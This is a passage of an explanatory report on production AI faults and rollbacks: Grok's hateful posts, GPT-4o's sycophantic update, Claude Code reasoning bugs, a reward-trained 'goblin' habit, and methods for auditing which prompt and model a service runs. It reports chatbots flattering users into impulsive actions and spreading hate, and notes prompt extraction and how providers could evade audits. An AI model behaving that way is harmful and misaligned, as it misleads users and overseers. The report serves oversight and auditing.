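| Claude: requests on the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 30 | 44 | Investigation opened in late August |
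| Claude: stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 3 (Opus models) | 8 | Cause identified by 2 September |
| Claude: missing likeliest token | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 9–10 (Haiku 3.5) | At least 17 | Not published |
| ChatGPT: shorter Extended thinking | 10 January 2026 | 25 | 25 | Not published |
| Claude Code: medium effort | 4 March 2026 | Undated (notices in the program) | 34 | Complaints began soon after release |
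| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 15 | 15 | Cause took over a week to find |
| Claude Code: length limit | 16 April 2026 | 4 | 4 | By 20 April |
| Codex: reviewer prompt | 9 July 2026 | 4 | 4 | Not published |

For Claude Code and Codex, the count ends on the date each company released a corrected program. Users who installed it after that date had the fault for longer than the count shows.

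Finding the fault often took longer than repairing it. If xAI's "morning" means 6 AM to noon, its staff noticed the bad replies after 7 to 13 hours and switched the bot off 3 to 9 hours later. OpenAI took most of three days to conclude that GPT-4o was misbehaving, then edited the prompt the same night. Anthropic received complaints about Claude in early August 2025 but did not start investigating until late that month. It released the routing fix within about a week or two of starting the investigation.

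Medium effort lasted 34 days for a different reason. The fix required restoring one value, but Anthropic first tried to get users to change the setting themselves.

A fault's duration alone is a poor measure of harm, because some faults affected everyone and others very few people. Multiplying the duration by the share of traffic affected gives a fairer comparison. In its first 24 days, the misrouting affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, equivalent to a fault in every request for less than five hours. Even if the share had then stayed at its worst hourly value of 16% until 4 September, the total would have been equivalent to little more than one day of a fault in every request. ChatGPT's flattering update reached everyone within two days of its release and stayed live for about three more days.

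### The goblin habit that OpenAI trained by accident

OpenAI could not use any of these methods to reverse ChatGPT's growing use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin", because the habit had built up over several models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the company noticed the problem in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" and asked them to check those words too. Since the launch, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. An occasional goblin in a metaphor seemed harmless, and OpenAI was not especially alarmed.

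With GPT-5.4, the creatures became much more common. They were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, a style option whose system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Charter97's *OpenAI объяснила, откуда в ChatGPT взялись «гоблины»* (2026), a Russian-language report, says that such metaphors rose by 3,881.4%, or roughly fortyfold, under Nerdy between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The prompt asked for playfulness but not for goblins, so it could explain only part of the increase.

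OpenAI then used Codex to compare training answers to the same tasks, some with creature words and some without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The company had applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but as training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it.

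OpenAI attributes the habit to a feedback loop. Training rewarded playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. OpenAI then used some of the model's answers as examples for later training, which strengthened the habit. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

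The link to the reward signal is well supported, since the comparison held the task constant. The evidence that the habit spread from Nerdy to other answers is weaker, because something else in the training could have raised both rates together. OpenAI could settle the question by training the same model with and without that reward, but it hasn't published such a test.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy option in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then it had started training GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy option but used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. Going back to GPT-5.4 would have reduced the mentions of goblins without eliminating them, and would have meant giving up a better model.

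OpenAI gave Codex a new instruction for GPT-5.5: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. The line appears twice in the prompt, as Gizmodo reported in *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*.

### What the instruction left in the weights

The instruction makes Codex less likely to use creature words, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so the habit can return wherever the instruction is missing. Users of OpenClaw, a separate program for running AI agents, were among the first to notice the habit, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* (2026). Gizmodo reports that Barron Roth, a Google employee, searched his chat logs with OpenClaw agents that ran on GPT-5.5. One agent had written "goblin" several times in a single day, apparently to mean something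 like "thingy". Nick Pash, who works on Codex, replied that this was "indeed one of the reasons" for the instruction.

OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the lines about goblins, for people who want to "let the creatures run free". The offer makes sense only if the company expects the habit to return when those lines are removed.

The ban is also broader than the fault. It covers "other animals or creatures", which includes frogs, although OpenAI had found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. But it covers only creatures, so the model may still be overfamiliar or whimsical in other ways.

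Future editors need to know why a line like this is there. Gizmodo's reporter couldn't work out its purpose and wondered whether OpenAI had added it to detect attempts to manipulate the prompt. An engineer who later shortens the Codex prompt, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's, could be equally puzzled and delete it. Anthropic made a similar mistake in August 2025, when it removed an old workaround that was hiding a second fault. A note beside the line would prevent this by naming the models that need it and a test that shows when they no longer do.

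### Published posts and old conversations

Removing a bad instruction doesn't remove what the model wrote while it was active. X no longer shows many of Grok's posts from 8 July 2025, but PolitiFact could still describe them from screenshots. Copies like these can also affect other models, as happened when Grok 4 found the "MechaHitler" meme in a web search and adopted the name.

A chat can preserve the fault in a similar way, because the harness sends earlier answers back to the model with each new message. Suppose someone asked ChatGPT about a business plan on Saturday 26 April and got extravagant praise. If they continued the same chat on Wednesday, the restored model received that praise as part of the history and might well have given answers consistent with it. Starting a new chat avoids this only if the product hasn't saved the earlier conclusion as a memory. OpenAI found that memory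 made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a general effect. The company could have marked the withdrawn model's answers so that the harness left them out or included them with a warning.

A fault can also persist in programs that are already running. In Claude Code, the bug deleted reasoning for as long as the affected process ran, and the fix came in a new version of the program. Someone who left a session open on 10 April presumably still had the bug until they updated and restarted.

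### Finished work and users who want the old behaviour

Code that Claude wrote with half its reasoning missing stayed in programmers' projects after the repair, and nobody has estimated how much of it needed correction. Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers on 23 April 2026, which made up for some of the lost allowance but not the lost time. With a record of the affected sessions, it could also have told people which files to recheck.

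Rolling back a model does not retract the advice it has already given. OpenAI admitted that the flattering model could validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions, and that people had come to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice". Someone who quit a job that weekend on ChatGPT's encouragement would not have learned from a rollback that the encouragement was faulty. A notice in the affected conversations might have reached them, but OpenAI explained the problem on its website instead.

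Some users also want the withdrawn behaviour back. After xAI repaired Grok, trolls called for the return of "MechaHitler" and one user complained that the bot had been lobotomised, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI could safely ignore them, but the users who protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o had a better case, because some had built their work around it and OpenAI had given them no warning. The longer a change stays live, the more people adapt to it, so a late rollback can disrupt users almost as much as the original change did.

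### Automatic triggers that could have fired

An automatic trigger consists of a measurement, a limit and an action, such as restoring the previous prompt when flagged replies exceed a certain number. One would have been fairly easy to build for Grok in July 2025. Suppose the bot wrote 1,000 replies an hour overnight, a hate-speech classifier normally flagged one of them, and the revived instructions raised this to 20. A trigger set to fire at eight flags in an hour would almost certainly have fired in the first hour. If ordinary flags arrived independently, it would fire by mistake about once in eleven years.

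Flags come in clusters because one ugly thread can produce several, so the rule should count threads instead of replies. People could also abuse the rule to force a bot offline whenever they liked, as the neo-Nazi accounts that goaded Grok could have done. That is a reason to restore the previous prompt first and switch the bot off only if the flags continue.

Counting the answers that contained each word would have revealed the increased use of "goblin". If 100 answers in a million contained it before GPT-5.1, a 175% rise would bring that to 275, a difference of about nine standard errors. A program could check 50,000 words this way with almost no false alarms from chance. But a new model changes the frequency of many words for good reasons, so a person would have to review the flagged words before deciding whether to withdraw the model.

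For other changes in the table, the obvious measurements would have made the change look like an improvement. Users gave the flattering GPT-4o better ratings, and Claude Code's length limit and lower effort saved tokens, as Anthropic intended. A rollback trigger can separate an accident from a loss the operator has accepted only if the team writes down beforehand how large a loss it will accept.

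No company reports that an automatic trigger reversed any change in the table. Anthropic could have set an alarm on the number of short requests sent to long-context servers, but its postmortem doesn't mention one. OpenAI had no live measure of sycophancy, but it was already counting the content flags that led it to withdraw the new o4-mini snapshot in June 2025.

What an automatic trigger does should also depend on how the change is reversed. A program can easily restore a prompt or a setting on its own servers. Moving all of ChatGPT to another snapshot took OpenAI about a day and needed careful handling, so a trigger for that kind of change would do better to stop the rollout and alert an engineer. To stop the April 2025 rollout, it would have had to fire before the rollout finished on Friday, two days before OpenAI's staff reached their own conclusion.

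## Checking from outside which prompt and model are running

Users usually learn about a rollback from the company that carried it out. To check the company's account, they can read its published prompts and release notes, look at the model names its servers return, try to extract the running prompt, or test the answers statistically. They often need several methods because each can miss a change that another would reveal.

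### Published prompts at Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its Claude apps in August 2024 and promised to keep them up to date (Willison, 2024, *Anthropic Release Notes*). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compares eight AI companies and lists three updates each for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Because Anthropic keeps the old versions online, Willison (2026) could turn its prompt page into a dated history and compare the prompts for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 line by line. But the page omits the tool descriptions that Claude also receives. Willison got those by asking Claude for an exact copy.

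xAI opened its GitHub repository in May 2025, after the second Grok episode. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* called this a first for a frontier AI company, but Anthropic had published its prompts nine months earlier. By November 2025 the repository covered the main Grok assistants, the bot on X and a text that xAI places ahead of requests to its API. The Future of Life Institute's list of its contents does not include the personas whose prompts 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* found exposed on Grok's own website. One of these instructed Grok to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world.

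xAI apparently stopped maintaining the repository. In September 2026, xAI's page on GitHub gave 18 November 2025 as the date of the last update to the Grok prompts. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an independent tracker, had put the last commit six months back in May 2026, which matches. xAI updated six of its other repositories in August and September 2026. Either it did not change a word of these prompts for almost ten months, or the public copy is out of date. The second is much more likely, since xAI had edited the prompts several times in July 2025 alone.

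A published prompt file can differ from the running prompt even when nobody means to hide anything. At xAI, someone had to copy each new version to GitHub by hand, and in July 2025 Willison urged the company to automate the updates. Other code can add text that the file doesn't contain, as happened with Grok that month, and an A/B test can give some users a different prompt.

OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's system prompt, but it publishes the instructions for its coding agent in the open Codex repository. These are better evidence than a copied file because Codex sends them from the user's computer, where the user can compare the installed program with the public code or record what it sends. Neither check reveals the system message, which OpenAI's server controls. xAI has since released the code of its coding agent, Grok Build, including the main prompt. Willison found that xAI had published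 the code in a single commit, so readers could not see how the prompt had changed.

An operator could make its published prompt easier to check by returning with each answer a hash, a short code computed from the operator's part of the prompt. Anyone could then compute the hash of the published file and compare the two. A dishonest operator could still return a false hash, but if an operator forgot to update the published file, the comparison would reveal it on the first day.

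### Release notes, model names and fixed snapshots

Release notes sometimes reveal changes that users could hardly discover otherwise. For example, Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code records that the program moved users' saved choice of "Fable 5.1" to the more general name "fable", which Anthropic can presumably point at a later model. An entry like this is good evidence of a change, but its absence is only weak evidence that nothing changed. OpenAI mentioned its accidental cut to ChatGPT's Extended thinking only when it reversed the cut 25 days later.

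Many APIs also return a model name with each answer. The server software writes this name, so it can reveal a switch that the operator did not announce, as Codex's logs did in February 2026. But the operator controls the name, so a dishonest operator could return the name of the model customers paid for even when a different model answered.

Asking the model what it is works less well. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several open models identity questions 500 times each. The models could usually name at most their family or developer, and they correctly answered fewer than 5% of direct questions about their size or numerical precision. When the researchers added a system prompt that said "You are LLaMA", models from other companies often claimed to be LLaMA.

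Developers who need stable behaviour can request a fixed snapshot by its dated name. If the provider honours the request, the weights stay the same, but the serving code, the chips and any text the provider adds can still change. In August 2025, faults at Anthropic degraded answers from snapshots whose weights had not changed. A snapshot also doesn't fix the harness, so a software update can make a coding agent start deleting its own reasoning even though it still calls the same model.

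A provider can even redirect a model's name to a different model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes how Together AI, which hosts open models, began answering requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 with Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a model twice the size. Together AI announced the redirection in its public changelog, but a program that requested the old name would have kept running without an error.

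### Prompts that users extract

A prompt extracted from a model is weak evidence by itself, and a model that can search the web may print a copy that someone else posted online. In July 2025 an anonymous user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version, refused to show its prompt. Willison first treated this as a deliberate restriction. He then added that the website might be failing to display the prompt's formatting, and that the fragments Grok printed might have come from a web search that found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt.

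Extracted text is more convincing if several people get the same words in new sessions with web search off. Even then, it shows only that the model received those words, and the prompt may contain others. For a program on the user's own computer, recording the outgoing request is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the model repeating its prompt.

A recorded request, together with the program's version number, could settle a dispute about Claude Code. Anthropic says it removed the length limits from the prompt on 20 April 2026, but a user claimed they were still there afterwards. Nobody has confirmed the user's claim. The user may have been running an old version of the program, or may have seen a different instruction about brevity.

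### Testing whether two sets of answers differ

When the model's weights are public, an auditor can run the model and compare its answers with the service's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only text:

1. Choose 25 prompts and generate ten answers to each with the reference model, up to 50 tokens long.
2. Get ten answers to each prompt from the service, with the same sampling settings.
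3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token.
4. Calculate the distance between the two sets of answers from the average number of matches.
5. Shuffle all 500 answers into two random groups many times, and see how often chance alone produces a distance as large.

The distance is

D = (matches within the reference) + (matches within the service) − 2 × (matches between them).

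Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two service answers match at 13, and a reference answer and a service answer match at 11. Then D = 12 + 13 − 2 × 11 = 3. If the service ran the same model in the same way, all three averages would be nearly equal and D would be close to zero. If only 4 of 1,000 random shuffles give a D of 3 or more, the p-value is 0.004 and the auditor concludes that the service differs from the reference.

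With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% for detecting models that the researchers had watermarked or quantized (stored with less precise numbers). In summer 2024, they tested 31 commercial endpoints (each a model offered by a particular provider) for Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of Meta's published weights. Some endpoints' answers differed as much as another model's would, although the test can't show whether the provider had substituted one. Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of the researchers, cofounded that company.

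Passing the test doesn't prove that a service runs the advertised model unaltered. *Model Equality Testing* found much lower power to detect a model run at 16-bit precision. Cai and colleagues found that with smaller models the test usually detected quantization in fewer than 20% of attempts. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5, warns that the test covers only the prompts sampled. A provider could recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

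A provider that substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests is especially hard to catch, because the distance D shrinks with the square of the substituted share. If substituting the model for every request gives D = 3, doing so for 10% of requests gives D = 3 × 0.1² = 0.03, which random variation easily hides.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this by examining answers one at a time. It uses the advertised model to calculate how surprising each answer is. A different temperature or default system prompt tends to make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising, so the method first adjusts for any shift in the whole batch. It then counts the answers that still stand out and compares that count with the counts from many honest configurations.

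With 200 requests, the method detected 10% substitution in at least 69% of simulated audits in 13 of 16 settings. When no model had been substituted, it raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits. The test by Gao and colleagues, adapted to the same conditions, detected none of the 10% substitutions. The company tested its own product idea against rival methods it had adapted itself, so other researchers should repeat the comparison. *API-TAIL* also reports that the method never detected 10% substitution in ordinary use, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was the previous Qwen release from the developer's own platform.

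*API-TAIL* is also designed to ignore ordinary differences in system prompts. This helps users check whether a provider is serving the model it claims to serve, but a clean result is little evidence that the provider has left the prompt unchanged.

### Watching a closed model for changes

Outsiders have no reference copy of Claude, ChatGPT's models or current versions of Grok, so they can only compare a service's answers with its earlier ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* did this by sending the single letter "x" every hour and recording the probabilities for the first token of the answer. Over more than four months it flagged 37 suspected changes, including 34 in open-weight models and one in Grok 4. It flagged none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but it counted only large shifts, so it may have missed smaller ones.

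The researchers asked some of the providers what had happened. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details. The method also requires providers to return these probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many providers, did so. According to Cai and colleagues, Anthropic's API did not return them as of March 2025.

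Chauvin and colleagues use only the text of the service's answers. They look for very short prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the answer. At temperature zero, the service sometimes returns one and sometimes the other, but even a tiny change to the model can make it return the same one consistently. Three identical answers in a row may therefore mean that the model has changed, although with a perfect tie they also occur by chance a quarter of the time. Five such prompts would each give three identical answers by chance only about once in 1,000 checks, so that result is much stronger evidence of a change.

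The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. They found eight. One was Together AI's redirection of the Mistral model, which the changelog confirmed. For most of the others, nobody outside the provider knows what changed.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Reported cost | Can it tell a prompt edit from a model change? |
|---|---|---|---|
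| Gao and colleagues | Reference weights; text answers | Under $1 per audit | No |
| *API-TAIL* | Reference weights; text answers | Under $0.16 in API charges, plus 2–8 minutes on a graphics chip | Partly, by adjusting for many ordinary prompt differences |
| *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* | Probabilities from the service | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | No |
| Chauvin and colleagues | Text answers at temperature zero | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | No |

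The costs in the last two rows assume the price of GPT-4.1. At these prices, a university or a newspaper could monitor hundreds of endpoints. But the tests use APIs, and companies often give their apps different system prompts from their APIs. Monitoring xAI's API would not have revealed the edit that made the Grok bot on X talk about "white genocide" in May 2025.

Stronger proof requires the provider's help. Cai and colleagues suggest trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that can certify what software and weights they have loaded. A provider could use one to prove which model answered and include the system prompt in the certificate. Mathematical proofs of a model's output don't need special chips, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* notes that they take several minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

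### The audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions

On 2 April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, complained on GitHub that Claude Code had become "unusable for complex engineering tasks" since February. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* reports that she supported the complaint by analyzing 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning and 234,760 tool calls in 6,852 session files, which Claude Code saves on the user's computer.

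It is unclear whose sessions these were. In a GitHub post, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) shared an analysis with the same totals and wrote that Claude had produced it from "my extensive data". He added that Claude had deleted his logs for January, the last month he was satisfied with it. He therefore had only summaries for the most important part of the comparison.

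The analysis linked the decline to a feature that hid Claude's reasoning and whose name included the date 12 February. Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied as bcherny on Hacker News that the feature changed only the display, not how much Claude reasoned. Hiding the text also saved the time needed to summarise it.

Session files can't settle this disagreement. McCanna explains in *The text in Claude Code's extended thinking* that they contain a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. If the summaries become shorter or disappear, the model may be thinking less, or Claude Code may be saving less of what the model thinks. Tool calls are better evidence because the files record what the agent did. An auditor can count, for instance, how often the agent read a file before editing it. But those counts can also change because the programmer has moved on to a harder project.

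Three weeks after the complaint, Anthropic's postmortem partly supported it. The two faults introduced in March, lower default effort and deleted reasoning, fit the analysis's general claim that Claude was working with less reasoning. They also fit its author's description of March as "a complete and utter loss".

The postmortem did not support the analysis's explanation. It didn't list the hidden reasoning as a cause, and the earliest fault it identified began in March, whereas users had complained about February. The feature blamed in the analysis may even have been the display change that, according to Anthropic, prevented the deletion bug in most command-line sessions.

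Claude may also have had a separate bug in February. In a later discussion started by bcherny, a commenter understood Cherny to be describing a bug in which Claude sometimes allotted too little reasoning to a task. Anthropic's list of three causes did not include such a bug, but the company compiled the list itself, so the omission does not prove that nothing else went wrong in February.

### Legal duties to report a change

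The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and US federal procurement policy do not require companies to report every prompt edit or routing change. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models comes closest. Under Measure 7.1, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, companies that sign the code commit to including the system prompt in a report on the model. The report goes to the EU's AI Office, so it doesn't help users check what is running. Companies must update it if a change seriously weakens their case that the model's risks are acceptable. A prompt edit that asks for shorter answers would hardly do that, but removing an important safety instruction might.

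The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new assessment when a company substantially modifies a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants. A prompt edit can count as a substantial modification if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. General chatbots such as Grok and ChatGPT mostly fall outside this rule unless someone uses them for a high-risk task.

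California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified", but the phrase fits a newly trained snapshot more naturally than an edited prompt. Sending users to a model the developer has already reported on would probably not require another report. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, but these involve dangers such as deaths, injuries or catastrophic risks, so a chatbot that flatters its users or posts political remarks would not normally qualify.

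A July 2025 executive order on federal procurement told officials to let vendors show their models' ideological leanings by disclosing the system prompt or other documents. The order does not require vendors to report later edits. An agency can use its contract to require the vendor to report changes to the prompt or model, and to secure a right to test the service.
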